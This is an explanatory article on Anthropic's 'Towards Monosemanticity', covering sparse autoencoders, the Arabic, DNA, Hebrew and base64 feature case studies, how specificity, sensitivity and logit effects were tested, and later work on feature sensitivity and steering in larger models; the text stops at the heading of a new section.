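# Testing whether learned features are interpretable: the case studies and scores in Anthropic's Towards Monosemanticity

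## The model, its learned features and the claims to be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by breaking it into components that people can understand. A poor choice of component leaves the network as opaque as before. In October 2023, a team at the AI company Anthropic proposed a new kind of component in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They used a method called a sparse autoencoder to extract several thousand "features" from a very small language model, and argued that these features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. Much of the paper tests that claim.

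### Tokens, neurons and logits

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or fragments of characters. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), and the model's layers add to it. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at one token can reflect earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. In the paper's model, the MLP multiplies the vector by a table of learned weights to get a longer list of numbers, replaces negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second table to return to the original length.

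Each entry in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation there is above zero. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

One way to interpret such a network is to collect the text on which a single neuron fires and write down what the passages have in common. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the paper's model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire can't tell which of the four is present, and switching it off to change how the model handles Korean may also affect how it handles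 citations.

Bricken and colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. This can work if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one token, so they seldom interfere with each other.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. The 2023 paper gives a counterexample. Suppose that text comes in four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and that a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability) is ¾ ln 3, or about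 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. Because of this reasoning and some failed experiments, the team stopped trying to train models with monosemantic neurons and instead decomposed an ordinary model after training.

It is less clear now than in 2023 how bad neurons are as a unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of components that could explain how Llama 3.1 8B, a far larger model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough, roughly as compact an explanation as one built from autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons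 in recent models are polysemantic over their full range of activation, but that their strongest activations are about as interpretable as those of learned features. The four-way neuron is still a problem, but perhaps a smaller one for a researcher who needs only the strongest activations.

### The model and the sparse autoencoder

The model is a transformer with one layer, token vectors of 128 entries and an MLP of 512 neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a lot of scientific writing and code. The model was very small even by the standards of 2023, and Anthropic later described it as a "toy" model.

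The team chose a one-layer model because it probably has fewer features to find and takes little compute to train for a very long time, which they thought might give cleaner representations. Only the conversion to logits follows the model's single MLP, so a feature's effect on the logits is close to proportional to its activation and easy to calculate. Towards Monosemanticity acknowledges that this near-linearity may also make its results less likely to carry over to models with many layers.

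For each token, the 512 neuron activations form a vector **x**. The aim is to rewrite this vector as a sum of a few features:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i, a fixed vector of length one with an entry for each of the 512 neurons. The number fᵢ(**x**) is the feature's activation, or how strongly the feature is present at this token, and **b** is a constant offset. A feature is therefore a pattern across the neurons. Anthropic compares neurons to letters, features to words, and an internal state of the model to a sentence.

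Because there are more features than neurons, infinitely many combinations of features would fit the same neuron activations. For example, there may be 512 known neuron activations and 4,096 unknown feature activations. Only the requirement that nearly all the unknowns be zero narrows the choice. Finding the best sparse solution exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the team used an approximation.

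That approximation is the sparse autoencoder, a small network whose task is to reproduce its own input after passing it through a wide middle layer. Its first half, the encoder, calculates the feature activations:

f(**x**) = ReLU(W_e (**x** − **b**) + **b**_e)

The encoder subtracts the offset from the neuron activations, takes a weighted sum for each feature using the weight table W_e, adds a second offset **b**_e, and sets any negative result to zero. A feature whose sum is 3.2 has an activation of 3.2, and one whose sum is −0.7 is off. The decoder then multiplies each activation by its feature's direction and adds everything up, as in the first equation, to produce the reconstruction, **x̂**.

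Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total feature activation and so pushes most features to zero. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Every direction has a fixed length of one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

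To make the training data, the team ran the model on 40 million passages and recorded the vector of neuron activations at 250 tokens in each. The autoencoder trained on about 8 billion of these vectors without repeating any. Stronger algorithms for this kind of problem exist, and the team tried several before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model cannot access. An autoencoder has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so an MLP layer can plausibly pick out the features that an autoencoder finds.

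### Runs and notation

The team trained many autoencoders on the same model, which they call A. The first run in the main series, A/0, has 512 features, as many as there are neurons. A/1 has 4,096, eight times as many, and most of the paper's detailed analysis is of this run. The series goes up to A/5, which has 131,072 features. A feature's name gives the model, the run and the feature number, so A/1/3450 is feature 3450 from run 1 on model A. Neurons have names like A/neurons/489.

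A second model, B, has the same design and training text as A but different random starting weights. It has its own matching autoencoder runs, such as B/1, so the team can check whether a feature found in one model also appears in the other.

### Why one score was not enough

Bricken and colleagues found no measure of interpretability comparable to the loss on unseen data, which is usually used to judge machine learning methods. The autoencoder's loss measures accuracy and sparsity, not how understandable the features are. The team also tried a score based on information theory, reasoning that the best decomposition should give the shortest combined description of the autoencoder and the data. That score did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed, and it could even rank runs with hundreds of features active per token above much sparser ones.

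In Towards Monosemanticity, the researchers used several signals together to guide their work. They read through features by hand, checked how many features were in use and how often each one fired, tracked the reconstruction error, and experimented on artificial data where they knew the right answer. None of these is conclusive, and the paper says that better metrics would help.

Later work has mostly made the problem look worse. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate feature to every possible input, making it perfectly sparse and perfectly accurate while explaining nothing. They therefore built a suite of eight measures, and found that gains on the usual scores did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

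In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations well also recover the true features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reached 71% explained variance, a measure of how much of the activations' variation the reconstruction captures. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The team also trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts frozen at random values, and these scored close to fully trained ones on standard measures. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

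The standard measures also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from the SAEBench suite and found that two of them, at some settings, gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained. Most of the others were too noisy to distinguish similar autoencoders reliably. The underlying problem, already present in 2023, is that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

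One piece of evidence, a feature's effect on the model's predictions, comes from outside the autoencoder's training. The autoencoder is trained only on neuron activations, and its loss doesn't depend on what the model predicts. Activations reflect the text as well as the model, so a feature that fires on Hebrew might exist simply because Hebrew text looks distinctive, even if the model doesn't use the feature. But if the feature also makes Hebrew characters more likely to come next, the training objective can't have produced that match between what activates the feature and what it promotes, and the feature probably plays a part in the model's own computation.

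### Five claims about each feature

With no overall score to rely on, the team examined a few features closely. They chose four from run A/1, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols). For each one they tried to establish five claims:

1. The feature is specific. When it is on, the context it supposedly represents is usually present.
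2. The feature is sensitive. When that context is present, the feature is usually on.
3. The feature has a fitting effect on what the model predicts next.
4. The feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. A similar feature appears when the same method is applied to a different model.

*Towards Monosemanticity* puts more weight on specificity than on sensitivity, because specificity rules out features that, like the four-way neuron, respond to several unrelated things. A feature that fires on half of all Arabic text and on nothing else is incomplete but not polysemantic. One that fires on every Arabic token and also on recipes would be polysemantic.

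The fourth claim is needed because some neurons are already fairly interpretable, and an autoencoder that merely reproduced one of them would add nothing. In a comment published alongside the work of Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda reported that in his replication on another one-layer model, only 4% of feature directions were well explained by a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a different pattern in larger models. They studied 13 publicly available cases of transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to imitate what an MLP layer computes. Features that closely match one neuron were a minority of those learned, but they typically accounted for around half or more of all feature activity in the later layers. The fourth claim therefore needs to be checked for each feature, and confirming it in a 512-neuron model does not establish it for other models.

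"Different model" in the fifth claim means model B, which has the same design and training text as model A. A match shows that the feature can arise from more than one set of starting weights. It doesn't show that a model with a different design or different training text would develop the same feature, and Towards Monosemanticity calls such a match the most minimal kind of universality.

The team also acknowledges that the four features were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze." Each feature's context is largely defined by the characters in it. DNA sequences, for instance, consist of the letters A, T, C and G, so a short program can estimate how likely a string is to belong to the context, and the team can compare that estimate with the feature's activity across millions of tokens. Most features can't be checked this way. The paper's example is a feature for text about fantasy games,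 which no list of characters would identify. Success on all five claims would show that the model has features of the kind claimed, but not how common they are among the 4,096 it learned. The team needed a separate test on typical features to find that out, in which a human rater and a language model scored features and neurons side by side.

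## How to test when a feature fires

To measure specificity and sensitivity, Bricken and colleagues compared each of the four features with what they call a proxy, a computed score for how likely a string of text is to come from that feature's context.

### How the proxies work

Every proxy compares two probabilities for a string s:

score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the string's probability within the context divided by its probability in the training data as a whole. A positive score means the string is more likely in the context than in the training data overall. The team chose a logarithm because features add to the model's logits, which are also on a logarithmic scale, so they expected features to track this score.

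Towards Monosemanticity estimates P(s) by multiplying together the frequencies of the string's tokens in the data. It models DNA and base64 as random sequences of permitted characters, so each of the four DNA letters has probability 1/4. Suppose the tokens AGT and GCC each make up one in a million tokens of the data. The pair then has a probability of 10⁻¹² in general text, but six random DNA letters spell AGTGCC about once in 4,000 tries. The score is about 19, which strongly favors DNA.

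Arabic text is not a random sequence of letters, so the team used Bayes' rule instead:

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic)

Dividing both sides by P(s) gives a simpler form of the score:

score(s) = log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )

The remaining terms are easy to estimate because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks. If every character in the string is in those blocks, the team sets P(Arabic | s) to 1. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the score is ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. If even one character is outside them, the team sets P(Arabic | s) to 10⁻¹⁰, and the score drops to about −16.

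For each token, the program scores several strings that end there and keeps the highest score. An English word earlier in the passage therefore has little effect, because a shorter string leaves it out. But every string includes the token itself. Spaces, periods and other punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts count as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, so a feature that fires on them looks less specific to Arabic than it is.

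### The Arabic feature

Feature A/1/3450 fires on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use Arabic script. Measured by the proxy, Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 620 times its share of the data. Arabic script accounts for 25% of tokens at the weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5.

Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but three-quarters of the weakest activations are still on tokens that the proxy does not recognize as Arabic. Bricken and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for such mismatches. Some come from errors in the proxy, as with the shared punctuation. The autoencoder may also have learned a direction "at a slight angle" to the one the model uses, which would make the feature respond weakly to unrelated text. And an autoencoder with too few features may have to use one broad feature in place of several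 narrow ones.

The proxy probably doesn't fully explain the stray activity. The closest feature in model B, scored with the same proxy, is more specific at activations between 0 and 1, so at least some of the stray activity seems to depend on the particular model or autoencoder. The team accepts that some polysemanticity may remain at low activations.

Weak activations change the model's predictions least, because logit effects in this model are nearly proportional to activation. The team also weighted each activation by its strength and found that most of A/1/3450's total activation falls on Arabic script. These checks support reading the feature as an Arabic feature when it is strongly active, but they don't justify treating any activation above zero as a sign of Arabic.

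A/1/3450 does less well on sensitivity. In a random sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens of one byte each. A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second token, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. Other features therefore capture the Arabic text that A/1/3450 misses, but a user who watched only A/1/3450 would overlook it.

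To measure specificity and sensitivity together, the team calculated the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy over about 40 million tokens. It was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no linear relationship. Very different errors can produce the same correlation. For a rare context and a feature that is simply on or off, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity. It would be about 0.55 for a feature that fired only on Hebrew but missed 70% of it, and also for one that fired on every Hebrew token but for which 70% of the tokens it fired on were not Hebrew. Real activations vary in strength, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows why the team also had to look at individual examples.

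### DNA, Hebrew and base64

For the DNA feature, A/1/2937, the correlation with the proxy is 0.8, and many of the disagreements are errors in the proxy. The proxy accepts only unbroken runs of A, T, C and G, so it rejects sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT". It also requires at least two tokens, because a single token such as CAT may have nothing to do with DNA. In the team's random examples from several activation levels, the feature was indicating DNA in all but two of the cases where it and the proxy disagreed.

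In one example, the DNA feature fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence begins. That punctuation is not DNA, but biologists commonly write it before a sequence, and the feature helps the model predict the letters that follow. The feature can also fail to fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature.

The Hebrew feature, A/1/416, has a correlation of 0.55 with its proxy. When strongly active, it is highly specific to Hebrew, apart from spaces and punctuation that the proxy misclassifies. It also fires weakly on some other non-Latin scripts. The correlation may be lower partly because, as in Arabic, another feature fires on some of the script's tokens. Most Hebrew characters start with the same byte, and A/1/1016 fires on that byte when the tokenizer splits a character.

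The base64 feature, A/1/2357, has the lowest correlation, 0.38, which Towards Monosemanticity attributes mostly to an overly broad proxy. Hexadecimal strings use only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, which are all valid base64 characters, so they score highly on the proxy. But the model's autoencoder has a separate feature for them, A/1/3817. This explanation is plausible, but it means the correlation is weak evidence for the base64 feature. The examples at each activation level are stronger evidence that the feature is specific to base64.

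### One feature can split into several

A/1/2357 also misses some real base64, including single digits. The reason becomes clearer when the same context is traced through autoencoders of different sizes. A/0, the smallest, has one base64 feature, A/0/45, which seems to fire on every base64 token. In A/1, three features cover roughly the same tokens:

- A/1/2357 fires mainly on letters.
- A/1/2364 fires mainly on digits.
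- A/1/1544 fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text in ASCII, a basic set of letters, digits and symbols.

The digit feature reflects a quirk of the tokenizer, which normally merges two adjacent digits into one token. After a token with a single digit, the next token is therefore unlikely to start with another digit, even in a random string. The third feature, A/1/1544, was harder to explain. The team's first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the passages that activated each feature most. Only the passages for the third feature decoded to readable text.

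Bricken and colleagues call this pattern feature splitting. It also occurs outside computer data. A/0 has a general feature for "the" in mathematical writing, while A/2, with 16,384 features, has separate ones for "the" in machine learning, in abstract algebra and in the physics of gravitation. Some features split and then merge with parts of others, so the splits do not always form a neat tree.

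The team's proposed explanation is that the model has many similar features whose directions lie close together. A small autoencoder can't separate them, so it learns one direction that roughly covers the group. If so, researchers may not need to find a single correct number of features. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, compares using autoencoders of different sizes to viewing the same object at different resolutions.

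Feature splitting makes sensitivity harder to measure because the result depends on the label. "Base64" describes A/0/45 well but is too broad for A/1/2357, which would look more sensitive under the label "letters in base64". The narrower label is legitimate if it can be tested on new text, but if a researcher keeps narrowing it to exclude each miss, the test can no longer fail.

### Comparing features with neurons and with a second model

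A feature that passes these tests might still be a copy of an unusually clear neuron. The team checked for this in three ways with the Arabic feature, first by looking at the 20 passages that most strongly activated each neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic script in its top 20, and in just one passage.

Towards Monosemanticity then examines each neuron's coefficient in the feature's direction. The feature is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. If it were a copy of one neuron, that neuron's coefficient would be 1 and the rest would be 0. The three coefficients largest in magnitude are negative, so the feature's presence goes with lower activity in some neurons.

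Those contributions could still partly cancel out and leave one neuron that behaves much like the feature. So the team searched for the neuron whose activations correlate most with the feature's. They found this more reliable than picking the neuron with the largest coefficient, possibly because neurons' activations have different scales. The closest match, A/neurons/489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. It is also the closest match for the Hebrew feature. It makes sense under superposition for the Arabic and Hebrew features to share a neuron, because a passage is seldom in both languages.

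To compare with model B, the team looked for the feature in run B/1 whose activations correlate most with the original feature's on the same 41 million tokens. The table gives the results for all four features.

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Nearest neuron in model A | Best match in model B (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | 489: mixed non-English languages | B/1/1334 (0.91) |
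| DNA, A/1/2937 | 0.80 | 67: DNA is a tiny share of its activity | B/1/3680 (0.92) |
| Base64, A/1/2357 | 0.38 | 470: also code, HTML and parts of URLs | B/1/2165 (0.85) |
| Hebrew, A/1/416 | 0.55 | 489: mixed non-English languages | B/1/1901 (0.92) |

The proxy correlation is a poor way to rank the features, as the base64 row shows. A/1/2357 correlates with its proxy much less than the other features do, but it still has a close match in a separately trained model. Anthropic had also found a base64 neuron in earlier models with a different activation function, which is modest evidence that the concept is not specific to this design.

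The four features match better than most. The median correlation between a feature in run A/1 and its best match in B/1 was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons in the two models. Features are therefore more reproducible than neurons, but half of them have no match above 0.72. Some of these weaker matches may reflect a real difference between the models, and others may arise because the two autoencoders split the same group of features differently.

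### Is it safe to put specificity first?

Specificity matters most for ruling out polysemanticity, but when a feature is supposed to detect something, such as harmful requests, a miss can matter as much as a false alarm. In the one-layer model, partner features explained many of the Arabic feature's misses. Later studies of larger models give less reason to assume that partner features will explain a feature's misses.

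Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports an early attempt to measure sensitivity for concepts too vague for a character-based proxy. The researchers asked Claude to rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short passages, then checked whether the matching feature from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, fired anywhere in the highly rated ones. They had enough data for three features, which represented brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. All three did not fire in most of the relevant passages. For example, the tourist feature did not fire in a passage about the temple of Angkor Wat.

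As in Arabic, other features covered some of the gaps. One fired close to the word "brain", often where the brain-science feature did not. But the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept by combining interpretable features. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary, and three features are too few to show how common the problem is.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested far more features and did not use labels. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it and asked for 10 similar ones. Sensitivity was the share of the new passages on which the feature fired. They applied this method to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model.

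Of the 2,061 features they scored, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning a language model's description of the feature predicted its activity well. Of these apparently clear features, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Most interpretable features were also sensitive, but a high interpretability score did not guarantee sensitivity.

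Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Feature splitting alone should not cause this decline. If a feature fires only on digits in base64, its 15 examples will show digits in base64, and the new passages should too. Some of the decline may occur because a general feature can stay off whenever a more specific one fires. For example, a mathematics feature might not fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature does.

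To check that the new passages were fair tests, Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which was which. The raters judged that 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine ones. This check could still fail for a subtle feature. Few people could tell by eye whether a base64 string encodes readable text, so a feature like A/1/1544 might appear insensitive when it was working correctly.

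The study also left out rare features and those that stopped firing when the researchers shortened their examples. This removed 79% of features in the million-feature autoencoders and 51% in the smaller ones, so the averages describe the more common and probably simpler features.

### Contexts and the tokens that go with them

A feature can appear highly specific to a context when it detects only words that nearly always appear there. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for reasoning. They selected the 100 features in each autoencoder that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text, then added to the ordinary text a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

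That range includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. If only large effects count, the range is 23% to 66% in the 14 combinations from their three main models. For 248 features that the tokens did not activate, they had another language model write counterexamples. It wrote text that activated each feature but contained no reasoning, often using phrases such as "Let's break down". It also paraphrased real reasoning until the feature stopped activating. None of the 248 met the researchers' strict definition of a reasoning feature.

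Ma and colleagues also argue that the sparsity penalty encourages this. In their simplified model, an activation combines a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with variation from the reasoning, which is spread over many directions. An L1 penalty of weight λ shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. Suppose λ is 0.2, the cue has a strength of 1, and variation of the same total size is spread over 400 directions. The penalty reduces the cue to 0.9. The variation has a typical size of only 0.05 in each direction, below the cutoff of 0.1, so about 95% of its coefficients become zero and the autoencoder loses most of the reasoning.

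The result applies to features chosen for their association with reasoning, and does not show that features in general are token detectors. It also casts less doubt on the four case studies, since a feature that detects Arabic characters is an Arabic-script feature. The DNA feature uses some context, since it fires on punctuation that introduces a sequence. But ordinary text can't show whether a feature that supposedly represents fantasy games responds to the subject or to its vocabulary. A researcher would need to test it on passages that use words like "quest" and "dragon" but aren't about games, and on passages that are about the games but don't use those words.

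## How to test what a feature does, and how features chain together

A feature can fire on exactly the right text without affecting what the model predicts. To find out what their features do, Bricken and colleagues calculated which next tokens each feature should promote, removed features and measured how the predictions changed, and forced features on while the model generated text.

### Logit weights

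A logit weight is the amount by which one unit of a feature's activation directly raises or lowers one token's logit. Only a few steps separate the neurons from the logits in this model, so the team multiplied the feature's direction through all of them:

**v**ᵢ = **d**ᵢ W_down π L W_unembed

W_down is the MLP's second weight matrix, which turns 512 neuron activations into a vector of 128 entries. The next two factors approximate layer norm, a step that subtracts the average of the vector's entries and rescales the result. The matrix π subtracts the average. The rescaling changes from token to token because it depends on the whole vector, but the team replaced it with a fixed matrix, L. Finally, W_unembed turns the 128 entries into one number for each token in the vocabulary.

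Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between a feature's weights matter. The team shifted each feature's weights to make the median zero. If a feature has an activation of 5 and its weight for a token is 0.4, that token's logit rises by 2 compared with that of a token with the median weight, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about seven.

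The histogram of weights for the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, has two humps. Most of the vocabulary is in a large hump around zero, and a much smaller hump far to the right consists of Arabic characters and the byte tokens that help to spell them. The Hebrew feature has a similar second hump, and the DNA feature's top tokens are combinations of nucleotides such as AGT and GCC. By contrast, many of the top tokens for the neuron closest to the Arabic feature are Russian or Korean. Its weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on the whole, and some are negative.

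The base64 feature, A/1/2357, also has a second hump, but it blends more gradually into the first. A token is usually either Arabic script or not, whereas almost any short run of letters can appear in base64. For example, "fr" is valid base64 but also a common abbreviation for French. The model may already give it a fairly high probability, so it makes sense for the feature to raise that probability less than it would for a string rarely found outside base64.

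Logit weights can also explain why a feature fires where it does. A/0/341 fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical writing, but also on words like "special" and "this". Its weights raise the probability of words such as "denominator" and "latter", so the feature seems to predict the rest of a mathematical noun phrase, which can follow "special" or "this" as well as "the". Firing on those other words would look like an error if the feature represented the word "the".

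Bricken and colleagues give three reasons why logit weights might overstate a feature's importance. The weights could be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations. The feature might fire only where other features make the promoted tokens extremely unlikely. Or the fixed matrix used in place of layer norm might approximate it poorly.

### Ablation and pinning

Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. The team ran the model on a passage as far as the MLP layer, used the autoencoder to calculate the feature's activation at every token, and subtracted its contribution from the neuron activations:

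**x** → **x** − fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

The researchers subtracted the feature from the real activations, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how the log-probability of each token in the passage changed. They did not substitute the autoencoder's reconstruction for the activations, so reconstruction errors did not add to the measured effect. Because no attention follows the MLP in a one-layer model, removing a feature at one token changes only the prediction of the next.

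In one short passage, A/1/3450 was active on every token. Removing it made all the Arabic-script tokens less likely and the period more likely. The effects were similar but smaller in examples where the feature was about half as active. The feature lowered the probability only of punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Probabilities add up to one, so a feature that promotes Arabic characters must make some other tokens less likely.

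This result resolves all three concerns about logit weights because the team measured the effect at the feature's actual strength, with the other features present and the real layer norm in use. A small ablation effect would be harder to interpret, because if several features promote the same token and the model is already nearly certain of it, removing one changes little even though each contributes.

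The third test, pinning, forces a feature on where it would normally be off. The team gave the model the prompt 1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10, which has an obvious continuation, and held A/1/3450 at its highest observed value. The model then generated text consistent with the interpretation of A/1/3450 as an Arabic script feature.

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a feature in ordinary text, while pinning tests whether the feature can change the output when the rest of the text doesn't make that change likely. Pinning is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the Arabic feature would probably never reach its maximum activation in the middle of a list of numbers. But pinning would reveal whether a feature only appears to promote Arabic because it fires alongside the features that do.

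### Interference weights

Most of a feature's logit weights are close to zero but not zero. Bricken and colleagues think many of these small weights are "interference", a side effect of superposition. Because the features' directions overlap, a feature that promotes Arabic tokens also slightly raises or lowers the logits of thousands of unrelated tokens. The model might do better if all of those weights were zero, but it can't make them zero while representing so many features.

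The comparison with model B supports this explanation. The activations of A/1/3450 and its match, B/1/1334, correlate at 0.91, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23. Arabic tokens have high weights in both models. The weights of the other tokens show no clear relationship between the models, as expected if those weights are accidents that differ from one model to the next.

The most extreme case is a pair of features for citations to the journal PLOS ONE. A/1/3949 and B/1/3321 fire on "pone" in strings like "@pone.0082392" and predict the period that comes next. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated, and only the period has a high weight in both models.

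For example, suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and each model gives the period a weight of 3 and every other token an independent random weight with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between the models' weights would be only about 0.02. If the small weights instead had a correlation of −0.02 between the models, the overall correlation would be slightly negative. The features would still do the same job, because the small weights mostly affect tokens that the rest of the model already makes implausible.

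The team therefore needed a comparison that gave more weight to tokens that actually occur. For each position, they multiplied the feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that really came next:

attribution = fᵢ(current token) × vᵢ(next token)

A feature's weight for a token that never follows does not affect its attribution score. When the team compared features across the two models, the correlations between attribution scores closely tracked those between activations. Features that fire on the same tokens in both models therefore tend to help predict the same next tokens. The high activation correlations of the four case-study features are thus probably a fair guide to how similar their effects are in the two models.

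### Testing effects in larger models

In a model with many layers, later layers can strengthen a feature's effect, cancel it, or use the feature for something else. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied how well logit weights work in such models. They used autoencoders trained on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and calculated each feature's weights ignoring the later layers. They flagged features whose ten most promoted tokens were similar, both in spelling and in the model's representation, and whose effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

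On average, about a quarter of the features in each Gemma model passed. In Llama, almost none passed in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. The exact shares depend on where Liu and Deng set their cutoffs, but moving the cutoffs changed the trend with depth only a little. Many early features in Llama align with the table the model uses to turn input tokens into vectors, which suggests that they recognize the current token rather than directly predict the next one.

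To check whether the weights predicted real effects, Liu and Deng ablated 100 flagged features in each layer they tested. They used the text that activated each feature most and measured the change in the logit of its top token. As a control, they ablated an unflagged feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length. The flagged feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median logit changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for flagged features and 0.02 to 0.13 for controls.

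Logit weights therefore still identify real effects for some features, even after many later layers have acted. But the researchers measured these effects in each feature's strongest example and counted only the size of the change, not its direction, so the result doesn't show that a flagged feature usually promotes its top token in ordinary text.

Other features act mainly on attention, which compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at that position and earlier ones, then draws most heavily on the positions that match best. Liu and Deng calculated how each feature would alter the queries and keys in the next layer, flagged those with highly concentrated effects, and ablated them. Ablating the flagged query features changed attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating their controls, depending on the model and layer. For key features, the median ranged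 from 9 to 37 times. A list of the tokens a feature promotes would not reveal this role. Features in the one-layer model can't have it because the model's only attention layer comes before the MLP.

In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features specific to one language, which are a closer parallel to the Arabic feature. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 100 sentences in each language and 100 sequences of random tokens. For each language, they kept the features that fired in every sentence, then discarded any that also fired in every random sequence, since those probably respond to things like punctuation and spacing. This removed nearly all the candidates and typically left fewer than five features per language.

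Wong and colleagues then ablated the two strongest features for each language, one layer at a time. The model's loss rose substantially on text in that language and barely changed on text in others. The effects were generally larger in later layers. English was an exception. Ablating its features had almost no effect in most layers, possibly because the model spreads information about English across many features that also represent general concepts.

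Their method of ablation removes more than the one used on the one-layer model:

**x** → **x** − (**x** · **d**) **d**

Here **d** has length one, and the formula removes the whole component of **x** along the feature's direction. Suppose that component is 4, but the autoencoder gives the feature an activation of 3. Bricken and colleagues' formula would leave a component of 1, while this formula leaves 0. This formula can also change tokens on which the feature is off. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from other features with similar directions.

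Wong and colleagues also ran a scored test similar to pinning. They asked models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it, and added a combination of one language's features to the model's internal vector as it generated the translation. They scored whether the output was in the intended language and how closely it matched a reference translation. Averaged over twelve languages and three datasets, their method scored higher than the other steering methods they tested on all three models, but it beat the strongest of them by at most 2.7 points. This test is more demanding than pinning the Arabic feature because the output has to be in the right language and also be a good translation.

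### When one feature triggers another

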